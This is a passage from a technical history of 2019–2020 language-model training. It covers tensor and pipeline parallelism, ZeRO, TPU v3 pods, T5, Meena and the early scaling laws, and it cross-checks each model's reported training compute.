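Shoeybi and colleagues first measured how fast one V100 could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which just fitted in its memory. The GPU sustained 39 trillion FLOP/s, or 30% of its peak. They then increased the model size along with the number of GPUs, up to 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, which held 64 copies of the model, each split across eight GPUs. The cluster sustained 15.1 quadrillion FLOP/s. If all 512 GPUs had matched the speed of the single GPU, they would have reached 20 quadrillion, so the scaling efficiency was 76%. The paper also gives 74% in one place,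 but 76% fits the reported speeds.

Megatron-LM trained three GPT-2-style models on the same 174 GB of text, for 300,000 batches of 512 passages each. The figures for GPT-2 come from Radford and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 355 million | 19.3 | 45.2% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 17.5 | 63.2% |
| Megatron-LM | 2.5 billion | 12.8 | 61.7% |
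| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 10.8 | 66.5% |

On text held back from training, the largest model reached a perplexity of 9.27 (a loss of 2.23). Larger models did better on the WikiText-103 and LAMBADA benchmarks, but the gains from each doubling in size shrank. From 355 million to 2.5 billion parameters, each doubling lowered WikiText-103 perplexity by about 14% and raised LAMBADA accuracy by about 6 percentage points. From 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion, each doubling lowered perplexity by about 9% and raised accuracy by about 3 points.

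The comparison with GPT-2 is not quite fair on either benchmark. On WikiText-103 it favors Nvidia's model, because Nvidia's training text included Wikipedia, the source of the benchmark (though not the test articles), while GPT-2's did not. On LAMBADA it probably favors GPT-2, because Shoeybi and colleagues describe no filter like the one that raised GPT-2's score by about ten points.

The paper gives enough detail to check the model's training compute. The model trained on 300,000 × 512 × 1,024 tokens, or 157 billion, so the counting rule gives 7.8e21 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 9.1e21. At the reported training speed, the run would have taken 9.2 days, and 15.1e15 FLOP/s for that long gives a higher total of 1.2e22 FLOP. Most of the gap between the two calculations disappears if the FLOP/s figure includes recomputing activations, which would be a quarter of all the arithmetic. Excluding it would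 bring the total to 9.0e21, close to Epoch AI's figure.

At 15.1e15 FLOP/s, the 512 GPUs ran at about 23% of their peak. Utilisation was about 15% if we count only the 7.8e21 FLOP that training strictly required.

Epoch AI lists a 1.2-billion-parameter Megatron-LM trained with 1.1e22 FLOP on one chip, which is almost certainly a mistake. Shoeybi and colleagues used that model only as a baseline for measuring speed, and it is not among the models they trained and tested. The total may belong to the 8.3-billion-parameter model, for which the hardware method gives a similar figure of 1.2e22 FLOP.

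Shoeybi and colleagues also trained three models in the style of BERT, one the size of BERT-Large and two larger. Earlier researchers had found that BERT got worse when made bigger than BERT-Large. The Nvidia team fixed this by changing where each layer normalises, or rescales, the numbers that represent each token. After that change, larger models did better. Models with 336 million, 1.3 billion and 3.9 billion parameters scored 88.1, 90.2 and 91.2 on SQuAD 2.0, where RoBERTa had scored 89.4 and XLNet 90.6.

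The 3.9-billion-parameter model probably took more compute than the 8.3-billion-parameter one. As of the March 2020 version of the paper, it had trained on 1.5 million batches of 1,024 passages and was still training. If the passages were 512 tokens long, as in BERT, that training took about 1.8e22 FLOP, more than twice the counting rule's estimate for the larger model.

### Pipeline parallelism: GPipe and PipeDream

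Another way to divide a model is to give each chip a block of consecutive layers. A batch passes through the chips in order during the forward pass and in reverse during the backward pass. The chips exchange data only where one block ends and the next begins, so this method needs far less communication than tensor parallelism. But if the whole batch moves together, only one chip works at a time.

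*GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), a library from Google, reduced this idle time by splitting each batch into micro-batches. As soon as a chip finishes one micro-batch, it passes on the results and starts another. The table below shows the forward pass for four chips and four micro-batches, A to D.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
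| Chip 1 | A | B | C | D | – | – | – |
| Chip 2 | – | A | B | C | D | – | – |
| Chip 3 | – | – | A | B | C | D | – |
| Chip 4 | – | – | – | A | B | C | D |

Each chip works in four of the seven steps and is idle in the other three. For K chips and M micro-batches:

idle share ≈ (K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

With four chips, the idle share is 75% if the batch isn't split, 43% with four micro-batches and 16% with sixteen. Huang and colleagues found the idle time negligible once there were at least four times as many micro-batches as chips. Their measured idle time was lower than the formula gives, partly because chips can use some of the waiting time to recompute activations.

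Huang and colleagues' measurements agree well with the formula when there are many micro-batches. With 32 micro-batches, going from two chips to eight made training a transformer 3.5 times as fast, and the formula predicts 3.4. On GPUs without fast links, the speed-up was still 3.3. In a separate test of memory, they fitted a transformer with 83.9 billion parameters on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, each with 16 GB. The largest language model they actually trained had 6 billion parameters and translated 102 languages into English. It was better than a 1.3-billion-parameter version, though they saw diminishing returns at that size.

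GPipe needs large batches, with at least 64 micro-batches for sixteen chips, and very large batches can make training less effective. All the chips also have to finish a batch before any of them can update its parameters.

*PipeDream* (Harlap, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) avoided the wait by feeding in new batches continuously. Once the pipeline is full, each GPU alternates between a forward pass for one batch and a backward pass for another, and adjusts its parameters after every backward pass. A GPU's parameters can therefore change between a batch's forward pass and its backward pass. With four GPUs, the first one runs the forward pass of batch 5 after adjusting its parameters for batch 1, then adjusts them for batches 2, 3 and 4 before batch 5 returns for its backward pass. The gradients would then mix two versions of the model, and Harlap and colleagues found that this made the finished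 model less accurate.

Harlap and colleagues saved the old parameters until the batch came back. This kept the gradients consistent within each GPU but used extra memory. The adjustments were still slightly out of date, unlike GPipe's, which are the same as in ordinary training. PipeDream reduced communication by up to 95% compared with data parallelism and reached the same accuracy up to five times as fast. They measured this on image and video models much smaller than GPT-2, with slow connections between machines, where data parallelism does badly.

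Neither Megatron-LM nor Turing-NLG used pipelines. Pipelines can run over slower links than tensor parallelism can, so the two combine well. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported that a combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism could train a trillion-parameter model at 502e15 FLOP/s. The system used 3,072 GPUs at 52% of their peak speed. That was six times as many GPUs as Nvidia had used in 2019, and 33 times the total speed.

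### ZeRO

In October 2019, Microsoft researchers introduced ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), which removes the wasted memory in data parallelism. Ordinary data parallelism stores the same 16 bytes per parameter on every GPU. With ZeRO, each GPU permanently stores only a share of this data. Developers can apply ZeRO in three cumulative stages.

In stage 1, each GPU keeps the 32-bit parameters and Adam's averages for only its share of the model. With 64 GPUs, each one updates 1/64 of the parameters and then sends the new values to the others. In stage 2, each GPU also keeps gradients for only its share. In stage 3, it also stores only its share of the 16-bit parameters. Each GPU sends its parameters to the others just before they are needed, and the others discard them after use.

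The table shows the memory each GPU needs, excluding activations, where N is the number of GPUs. The figures for 175 billion parameters come from applying the same formulas to a model the size of GPT-3.

| | Bytes per parameter | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 GPUs | 175 billion parameters, 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 16 | 120 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Stage 1 | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB | 702 GB |
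| Stage 2 | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB | 352 GB |
| Stage 3 | 16/N | 1.9 GB | 2.7 GB |

Stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, in which the GPUs add up their gradients and send all the totals to every GPU. In these stages, each GPU receives only the totals for its own portion of the parameters, updates that portion, and sends it to the other GPUs. The updated parameters are the same amount of data as the gradient totals they replace. Stage 3 needs 50% more communication because the GPUs send out the parameters twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass.

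By the May 2020 version of their paper, Rajbhandari and colleagues had built only stages 1 and 2, but these were enough to train models of up to 13 billion parameters on 128 V100s without splitting any layers across GPUs. Each GPU ran at more than 40 trillion FLOP/s. With ordinary data parallelism, the limit was 1.4 billion parameters and the speed was less than half as high. Adding GPUs could also make each one faster, because each had less of the model to store and could use the freed memory to process more text at a time.

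For bigger models, the ZeRO paper combined its method with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism. Models of 8 billion to 100 billion parameters ran on 400 V100s at about 15e15 FLOP/s in total, and the largest model that ran efficiently had 170 billion parameters. With 16 GPUs sharing each layer and 25 copies of the model, the stage 2 formula gives about 27 GB per GPU for that model, which just fits in memory.

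These tests measured speed and were not complete training runs. By May 2020, 400 V100s could hold a model almost the size of GPT-3, but at 15e15 FLOP/s they would have needed at least eight months to do GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP, or nearly eleven months if that speed includes recomputed activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues likewise expected a trillion-parameter model, which stage 3 could fit on 1,024 GPUs, to take more than a year to train because clusters of the time were too slow. Once developers could work around the memory limit, cluster size and training time limited the models they could train.

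Companies also needed large clusters to develop these methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced 36 methods. Developing ZeRO took negligible total compute. Training with it gives mathematically the same results as training without it, so its developers only had to run it briefly to test its speed. But they needed 400 V100s for those tests, with a combined peak of 5e16 FLOP/s.

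Barnett's total is 6.98e22 FLOP for Megatron-LM, about 37 times GPT-2's training compute, and 1.85e21 FLOP for GPipe. The Megatron-LM total is a poor measure of how hard tensor parallelism was to invent, because by the counting rule more than half of it went to training the six models the paper reports, which showed that larger models were better. Barnett counts only published experiments, so the true totals were probably higher, although the researchers might have managed with less. Any limit that ruled out a cluster of a few hundred V100s would have made it hard to test ZeRO at its intended scale, even if the tests used little total compute.

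### Turing-NLG

On 10 February 2020, Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020) announced a language model with 17 billion parameters, twice as many as Megatron-LM. Microsoft offered academics a demonstration of the model for feedback and research. On the same day it released DeepSpeed, a free software library that includes ZeRO, according to NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World’s Largest Transformer Language Model*.

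Microsoft used both of the new methods. Neurohive's *Microsoft Trained The Largest NLP Model with 17 Billion Parameters* reports that Nvidia's Megatron-LM software split each layer across four V100 GPUs, and that DeepSpeed allowed larger batches with less tensor parallelism.

Microsoft needed ZeRO for this arrangement because four GPUs could not otherwise hold the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 272 GB, or 68 GB per GPU, which is more than twice what a V100 can hold. Epoch AI lists 256 GPUs for the run, enough for 64 copies of the model. With that many copies, stage 1 of ZeRO reduces the 68 GB to about 18 GB, and stage 2 to about 9 GB. With tensor parallelism alone, at least nine GPUs would have had to share each layer, and they would have spent more of their time communicating.

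Rajbhandari and colleagues report that each GPU sustained 41.4 trillion FLOP/s, about 40% more than in Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter run. Turing-NLG reached a perplexity of 10.2 on WikiText-103, compared with Megatron-LM's 10.8. This improvement of about 5% for a doubling in size was smaller than the gains between Nvidia's own models, though Microsoft may have used different training text.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.6e22 FLOP for Turing-NLG is easy to reproduce. Rajbhandari and colleagues show results across 300,000 batches. If each batch had 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, as in Nvidia's run, the model was trained on 157 billion tokens, which would have taken 6 × 1.7e10 parameters × 1.57e11 tokens, or about 1.6e22 FLOP. At the reported speed, 256 GPUs would have taken about two and a half weeks, or a little over three weeks if that speed includes recomputation.

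Turing-NLG was the largest language model yet published, but training it took only about half as much compute as training the smaller T5-11B. Google had trained T5-11B on what were probably more than six times as many tokens.

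## October 2019 to January 2020: Google's TPU pods, T5 and Meena

Nvidia's GPUs exchanged data quickly only inside a single server, which limited how finely Nvidia and Microsoft could split a model. Google designed its own chips and the network between them, so its researchers could use a thousand chips as one machine. They used these machines to train T5-11B, which took more compute than any earlier language model, and then Meena, a chatbot that took about three times as much as T5-11B.

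### TPU v3 pods

Google announced its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained models, in May 2016. By then it was already well into building a version for training, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the company's own retrospective. Google trained T5 and Meena on the third generation, TPU v3, which OpenAI had reportedly rented for GPT-2.

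TPU v3 hardware comes in four nested units. The memory sizes and core counts below come from *Density Matrix Renormalization Group with Tensor Processing Units* (2022), a physics paper whose calculations ran on half a pod.

| Unit | Chips | Cores | Peak FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | ½ | 1 | 6.2e13 | 16 GB |
| Chip | 1 | 2 | 1.23e14 | 32 GB |
| Board | 4 | 8 | 4.9e14 | 128 GB |
| Pod | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1.26e17 | 32 TB |

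The peak speeds assume 123 trillion FLOP/s per chip, as in Patterson and colleagues' *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Google's *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019) lists 420 trillion FLOP/s for a board and 107 quadrillion for a pod, which works out to a lower figure of about 105 trillion per chip.

*The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) describes a pod as eight racks of chips connected in a 32 by 32 grid. The grid wraps around at the edges, so every row and column forms a ring. Each chip has four links to its neighbours, at 70 GB per second each according to *TPU v4* (2023), or 280 GB per second together. That is close to the 300 GB per second of a V100 inside its server, but a pod's fast links connected chips across the whole machine. Google could therefore split a layer among 32 chips or more without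 the severe slowdown that Microsoft saw when it ran tensor parallelism across two servers.

Memory also limited the pods, since a TPU v3 chip has 32 GB, the same as the largest V100. Google still had to split its biggest models across chips, but it could do so without pipelines or ZeRO. Its researchers also saved memory with the optimiser Adafactor, which keeps roughly one running average for each row and column of a matrix, whereas Adam keeps two for every parameter.

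Google could also join pods together. In 2020 it linked four of them into a grid of 4,096 chips for a speed benchmark, although the links between pods were slower than those inside them, according to *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020).

### How Mesh-TensorFlow divides a model

Google split models across chips with Mesh-TensorFlow, software that Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018) introduced three months before GPT-2. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a matrix is a tensor with two dimensions. The developer names every tensor dimension, using names such as "batch" for the examples in a batch or "hidden" for the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward block. The developer also arranges the chips in a grid, or mesh, and names its dimensions, for example "rows" and "columns".

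A short list called a layout then assigns tensor dimensions to mesh dimensions. The software cuts each tensor with an assigned dimension into equal slices along that dimension, and copies the other tensors to every chip. Where an operation must add numbers from several slices, the software inserts an all-reduce.

The table covers a feed-forward block on n chips, with a batch of b examples and a hidden width of h. In the last row, the mesh has r rows and c columns. The last column gives the ratio of communication to computation, up to a constant that depends on the hardware.

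| Layout | Each chip holds | Communication ÷ computation |
|---|---|---|
| batch → all chips | all parameters, 1/n of the batch | n / b |
| hidden → all chips | 1/n of the parameters, the whole batch | n / h |
| batch → rows, hidden → columns | 1/c of the parameters, 1/r of the batch | r / b + c / h |

The top row is ordinary data parallelism, and the middle row is tensor parallelism. With 256 chips, a batch of 4,096 and a hidden width of 4,096, either one alone gives a ratio of 256/4,096, or 1/16. A 16-by-16 mesh that combines them gives 16/4,096 + 16/4,096, or 1/128, which is an eighth as much communication for the same work. With four times as many chips, the batch and width would only need to double to keep the ratio at 1/128.

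Some layouts are illegal, such as one that assigns both the batch dimension and the hidden dimension to the same line of chips. The results in the middle of the block have both dimensions, so chip 5 would hold only the fifth slice of the hidden numbers for the fifth slice of the batch, and no chip would compute the other combinations.

For a transformer, Shazeer and colleagues split the feed-forward width, the attention heads and the vocabulary along one mesh dimension and the batch along the other. Nvidia divided the feed-forward and attention parts in the same way ten months later. On 512 cores of the older TPU v2, Google trained a language model with 4.9 billion parameters in 13 hours, at more than half of the chips' peak speed. Google could therefore train a model three times the size of GPT-2 before GPT-2 existed. The run used only about 2.8e20 FLOP (13 hours at 6e15 FLOP/s), a seventh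 of GPT-2's total.

Mesh-TensorFlow was less attractive outside Google. Developers had to choose the layout by hand and match the slices to their cluster, and *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) adds that some features had been tried only on TPUs. On machines with GPUs, most of the computation sometimes ran on the CPUs instead.

### T5 and the question of four times the compute

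In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (October 2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues compared many of the ways researchers were then building language models. They gave every task the same format, with text as both input and output, so they could use the same model and training method for everything and change one choice at a time. To translate a sentence, for example, their model, T5, reads the words "translate English to German" followed by the sentence, and writes the German.

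Their baseline had 220 million parameters and trained on 34 billion tokens. By the counting rule for encoder-decoder models, this took about 2.3e19 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-1. They then trained it further on examples from each of two dozen tasks, a step called fine-tuning, and measured how well it did on them. One of the main benchmarks was SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests that most college-educated English speakers can do but that were hard for the systems of the time.

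Some choices affected the score much more than others. The encoder-decoder baseline, which learned by filling in blanks, scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE, while a GPT-style model that predicted the next token scored 56.5 for about the same compute. Removing most of the filters from the training text made it eight times larger but lowered the baseline's score to 68.0. The way words were blanked out made little difference, and Raffel and colleagues doubted that further work on it would help much.

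They then asked, "You were just given 4× more compute. How should you use it?" The table shows their results on SuperGLUE, GLUE (an older and easier collection of language tests) and SQuAD (scored by exact matches).

| Use of the compute | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Train 4× longer | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| 4× larger batches | 84.6 | 82.5 | 74.6 |
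| 2× larger model, 2× longer | 86.2 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| 4× larger model | 85.9 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| Average the answers of 4 models | 84.8 | 83.1 | 71.7 |

Every option beat the baseline, and a larger model did better than the same model trained for longer. The results don't settle whether it is better to double both size and training time or to quadruple the size, because the two options differ by less than one point and ten runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points on these benchmarks. Averaging the outputs of four models was best for translating into German and Romanian but barely helped on SuperGLUE. The table doesn't account for the extra compute a larger model takes each time someone uses it. A single fourfold increase in compute, starting from a small model, is also weak evidence for how to use a hundredfold increase.

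Raffel and colleagues then used far more than four times the compute, training five sizes of T5 on about a trillion tokens each, 32 times as many as for the baseline. The compute totals are from Brown and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 1.8e20 | 63.3 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 6.6e20 | 76.2 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 2.3e21 | 82.3 |
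| T5-3B | 3 billion | 9.0e21 | 86.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 3.3e22 | 88.9 |

The previous best score was 84.6, and people score 89.8. Each model took three and a half to four times the compute of the one in the row above, and the score rose by 12.9, 6.1, 4.1 and then 2.5 points. The gains must have shrunk partly because higher scores left less room to improve. T5-11B also set records on 18 of the 24 tasks, but on none of the three translation tasks, where other groups used more specialised methods.

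The shape of T5-11B suited Google's machines. It has the same number of layers as T5-Large and also represents each token with 1,024 numbers. Most of the extra parameters are in its feed-forward blocks, which expand those 1,024 numbers to 65,536. Raffel and colleagues widened these blocks because TPUs are most efficient at multiplying large matrices. The feed-forward width is also one of the dimensions that Mesh-TensorFlow splits.

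Hardware records allow a check on the compute. *Primer* (2021), a later Google paper, gives 10,249 TPU v3 days for T5-11B, which is 512 chips for 20 days. Patterson and colleagues report a measured speed of 45.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 37% of peak. These figures give 4.0e22 FLOP, about a fifth more than the count. The difference may be the decoder's work, which the count would leave out if the trillion tokens are only those the encoder read. T5's encoder reads passages of 512 tokens with 15% of them blanked out, and its decoder writes the missing words plus a marker for each gap, roughly another 100 tokens, or about a fifth as many.

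### Meena

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a Google chatbot that could talk about anything. Most chatbots of the time combined a language model with hand-written rules or a database of replies, and Adiwardana and colleagues wanted to know whether a big enough model could work without them. They trained Meena, which has 2.6 billion parameters, for 30 days on a full TPU pod. The training data contained 867 million examples from public social media conversations, each made up of a reply and up to seven of the messages before it.

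To test Meena, Google had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second criterion was meant to catch evasive chatbots. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, but none of its replies were specific. The final score is the average of the two percentages.

In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, people scored 86% and Meena 79%. The older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot both scored 56%, and Microsoft's DialoGPT scored 48%, although Google had to write part of DialoGPT's software itself. An earlier version of Meena scored 72%. Picking each token from the 40 most likely, instead of from the whole vocabulary, raised this to 74%. Adding a rule that removed repetitions, which had appeared in about a third of its conversations, raised it to 79%.

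Versions of Meena with lower perplexity received higher scores from human raters, and a linear fit explained 93% of the variation in those scores. This was relevant to compute because researchers already knew how to lower perplexity by training larger models for longer. If the trend continued, the same approach would eventually produce a chatbot that people rated as highly as a person, but Adiwardana and colleagues were unsure whether the trend would continue.

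### Estimating Meena's compute

The hardware method is simple here, because a full pod has 1,024 chips and 30 days is 2.59 million seconds. At 33% utilisation:

1,024 × 1.23e14 × 2.59e6 × 0.33 ≈ 1.1e23 FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's total. Patterson and colleagues report a measured speed of 42.3 trillion FLOP/s per chip for Meena, or 34% of peak, which supports the utilisation figure.

Estimating the compute by counting operations is harder. Adiwardana and colleagues say that each core processed eight examples of up to 256 tokens per step, and each step took about a second. The 2,048 cores together therefore processed up to about 4.2 million tokens per second. They put the total number of tokens processed in training at about 10 trillion. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token then gives 6 × 2.6e9 × 1e13, or 1.6e23 FLOP, almost 50% more than the hardware estimate.

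Most of that excess comes from using the wrong multiplier. Meena, like T5, is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder and decoder each process up to 128 of the 256 tokens, so an average token passes through half of the parameters, even though the decoder has 13 blocks and the encoder only one. A multiplier of 3 lowers the total to 7.8e22 FLOP. This is somewhat below the hardware estimate, which may be because the measured speed includes arithmetic that the rule omits.

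The number of steps is a more serious problem. At one second each, 30 days would be 2.6 million steps, but Adiwardana and colleagues mention 738,000 when they compare Meena with an ordinary transformer. That many steps would mean 3.1 trillion tokens and only 2.4e22 FLOP, less than T5-11B. The chips would then have run at 7% of their peak, which does not fit the measured speed. The researchers may have compared the two designs at 738,000 steps and then kept training Meena.

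| Method | Meena's compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 ÷ Meena |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 33% of peak | 1.1e23 | 2.9 |
| Count, multiplier of 6 | 1.6e23 | 2.0 |
| Count, multiplier of 3 | 7.8e22 | 4.0 |
| Count, multiplier of 3, 738,000 steps | 2.4e22 | 13 |

The hardware estimate is the best of these because it uses a speed that Google measured rather than a token count that the paper partly contradicts. But it is not precise enough to show that Meena passed 1e23. Meena most likely used at least twice as much compute as T5-11B and at most about half as much as GPT-3.

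### Cores, chips and boards

People often write "a TPU" without saying whether they mean a core, a chip or a board. Confusing a core with a chip changes an estimate by a factor of two, a chip with a board by four, and a core with a board by eight. The rental price given for GPT-2 on Hacker News was eight times too high for this reason.

An estimate of Meena's compute contains the same error. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the forum LessWrong, alexlyzhov (2021) put it at 1.8e23 FLOP. The calculation counts each of the 2,048 cores as a quarter of a board, which gives 512 boards. A board has four chips but eight cores, so there were only 256 boards. Correcting this halves the total to 9.2e22 FLOP. This is lower than 1.1e23 because alexlyzhov used Google's older peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP/s per board. With the uncorrected figure, GPT-3 would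 appear to have used only 1.7 times as much compute as Meena.

In the comments, Robi Rahman, one of the researchers behind Epoch AI's data, noticed a similar error in alexlyzhov's estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. He said the estimate mixed up chips and boards, and he lowered the total from 2e23 to 6e22. Nobody in the thread corrected the figure for Meena.

Published tables also disagree on how many chips trained T5. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 1,024 TPU v3s, while Epoch AI lists 512. The survey may have counted cores, or used the size of a full pod when T5 had only part of one. The 10,249 chip-days in *Primer* fit either 1,024 chips for about ten days or 512 for about twenty, so they don't settle the chip count, but the total compute is the same either way.

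### Why few people remember Meena

Epoch AI lists Meena as the first language model trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, and the first model of any kind to reach that level since DeepMind's Go programs of 2017. Most accounts of the period omit it and go straight from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

One reason is that Meena was small. In early 2020, companies advertised their models by parameter count, and Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as T5-11B. Within weeks, Turing-NLG set the record with 17 billion, using about a seventh of Meena's compute. Google's training setup limited Meena's size. Each core processed its own eight examples, so it apparently held a complete copy of the model, and 2.6 billion parameters at four bytes each take up 10.4 GB of a core's 16 GB of memory. Mesh-TensorFlow could have split a larger model across several cores, but Adiwardana and colleagues used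 a different program.

Most of Meena's compute therefore went into repeated passes over the same conversations. Adiwardana and colleagues report 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, although this seems to assume that every example was 256 tokens long. Counting examples instead gives about 49 passes, which is still high. Raffel and colleagues had found that their baseline model did as well when trained on text repeated 64 times as on fresh text, but slightly worse at 256 repeats and much worse at 1,024. They suspected that repetition would hurt larger models at fewer repeats. Meena did begin to overfit, and its developers had to add dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training to discourage memorisation. By their count, Meena processed nearly 4,000 tokens for every parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

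Meena was also built only for conversation, and Adiwardana and colleagues tested it on nothing else. They acknowledged that their fixed set of test conversations did not include basic arithmetic or harder factual questions. The paper therefore did not show whether so much compute had produced any wider ability, while T5 had results on two dozen tasks.

Hardly anyone could test Meena themselves, because Google published sample conversations but not the model. Google had released T5 with its training text and code, so other researchers could build on it. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 1e23 FLOP that anyone could download was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022.

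Adiwardana and colleagues never stated how much compute they had used. They gave the number of cores and the length of the run in one sentence, and readers had to work out the total to see that Meena had set a record. Brown and colleagues did not include Meena among the 17 models whose compute they calculated, so T5-11B has the second-highest compute in their list, after GPT-3.

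## January 2020: the scaling laws that argued for larger models

T5 and Meena had shown that more compute gave better results, but Google learned how much better only by training the models. A company considering a model a hundred times more expensive needed some way to predict the result. In January 2020, OpenAI published formulas for this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper predicted that language models would keep improving with more compute. Later research supported this prediction, but not the paper's advice to spend most of the added compute on making models larger.

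### Baidu's error curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had looked for a similar rule in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut training sets into pieces, each about twice as large as the last. They then searched for the best model for each piece and measured that model's error on the same held-back examples. The project took about 50 years of GPU time.

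In all four fields they tested, the error followed a power law:

error ≈ a × (training examples)^−b

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage, which depends on the exponent b. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents. The fields measure error in different ways, so the comparison is loose.

| Field | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
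|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.31 | 9× |
| Speech recognition | 0.30 | 10× |
| Translation | 0.13 | 220× |
| Language models, predicting characters | 0.094 | 1,600× |
| Language models, predicting words | 0.066 | 36,000× |

Language models improved the most slowly, but their curves were the most regular. Hestness and colleagues tried two quite different network designs for predicting words and found nearly the same exponent for both. The better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. This suggested that a new design would bring a one-off gain, while more data and larger models would keep bringing gains.

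The researchers expected every curve to flatten eventually, because some errors are unavoidable, but they had not reached that point in any real application. Their hardware limited how far they could test, since the largest models ran out of GPU memory and the longest runs took six weeks. They suggested using the curves to work out how much compute a given accuracy would require, although they had measured error against data, not compute.

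### How many chips can work at once

Even with unlimited money, a developer can use a thousand chips only if the training method gives them all useful work. Under data parallelism, this depends on the batch size. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei worked out how large a batch can usefully be.

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text, much as a poll is an estimate of public opinion. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each step nearly twice as useful. With a very large batch the estimate is already accurate, so doubling it wastes almost all of the extra compute. The change happens at roughly the gradient noise scale:

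noise scale = total variance of the gradient between examples ÷ squared length of the average gradient

McCandlish and colleagues also found a formula for the trade-off between training time and compute:

(steps ÷ minimum steps − 1) × (examples ÷ minimum examples − 1) = 1

Training would need the fewest steps with enormous batches and the fewest examples with tiny ones. The critical batch size is that minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps.

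| Batch size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Examples, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 11× | 1.1× |
| Critical | 2× | 2× |
| Ten times critical | 1.1× | 11× |

Training steps have to run one after another, so the number of steps determines how long training takes, while the number of examples processed determines how much compute it uses. Increasing the batch size from the critical value to ten times that value would require ten times as many chips and 5.5 times as much compute, and training would then finish in a little over half the time.

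The critical batch size varied widely between tasks. It was about 200 images for recognising handwritten digits, 15,000 for a large set of photographs, and at least 8 million frames for OpenAI's program that played the video game Dota 2. The noise scale, which is easy to measure during a single run, usually predicted the critical batch size to within a factor of ten. For a small language model, the critical batch size averaged about 100,000 tokens. This average is equivalent to about 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, so data parallelism could efficiently use only about 100 GPUs if each processed one passage.

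The limit was much higher for better models. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls, and that model size matters only because larger models reach a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues then measured the critical batch size for transformers:

critical batch size ≈ 2e8 tokens ÷ loss^4.8

This gives about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3 and 2.5 million at a loss of 2.5, or roughly 1,000 and 2,500 passages. Each passage could go to a group of chips sharing one copy of the model, so a run could use thousands of chips efficiently. Brown and colleagues also used larger batches for larger models, from half a million tokens for GPT-3 Small to 2 million for the 13-billion-parameter version.

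### The three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of the same type as GPT-2, with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers. They trained the models on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset.

Most of the training runs in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" lasted 250,000 batches of about half a million tokens. By the counting rule, training the largest model for that long would take about 1.2e21 FLOP, a little less than GPT-2 took. GPT-3 used over 250 times as much compute as such a run, so applying the paper's formulas to GPT-3 required a large extrapolation.

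The loss followed a separate power law for each resource, as long as the other two were plentiful:

| Limiting resource | Loss | Fall in loss from 2× | Fall in loss from 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8e13 ÷ N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens in the dataset (D) | (5.4e13 ÷ D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days (C) | (3.1e8 ÷ C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% |

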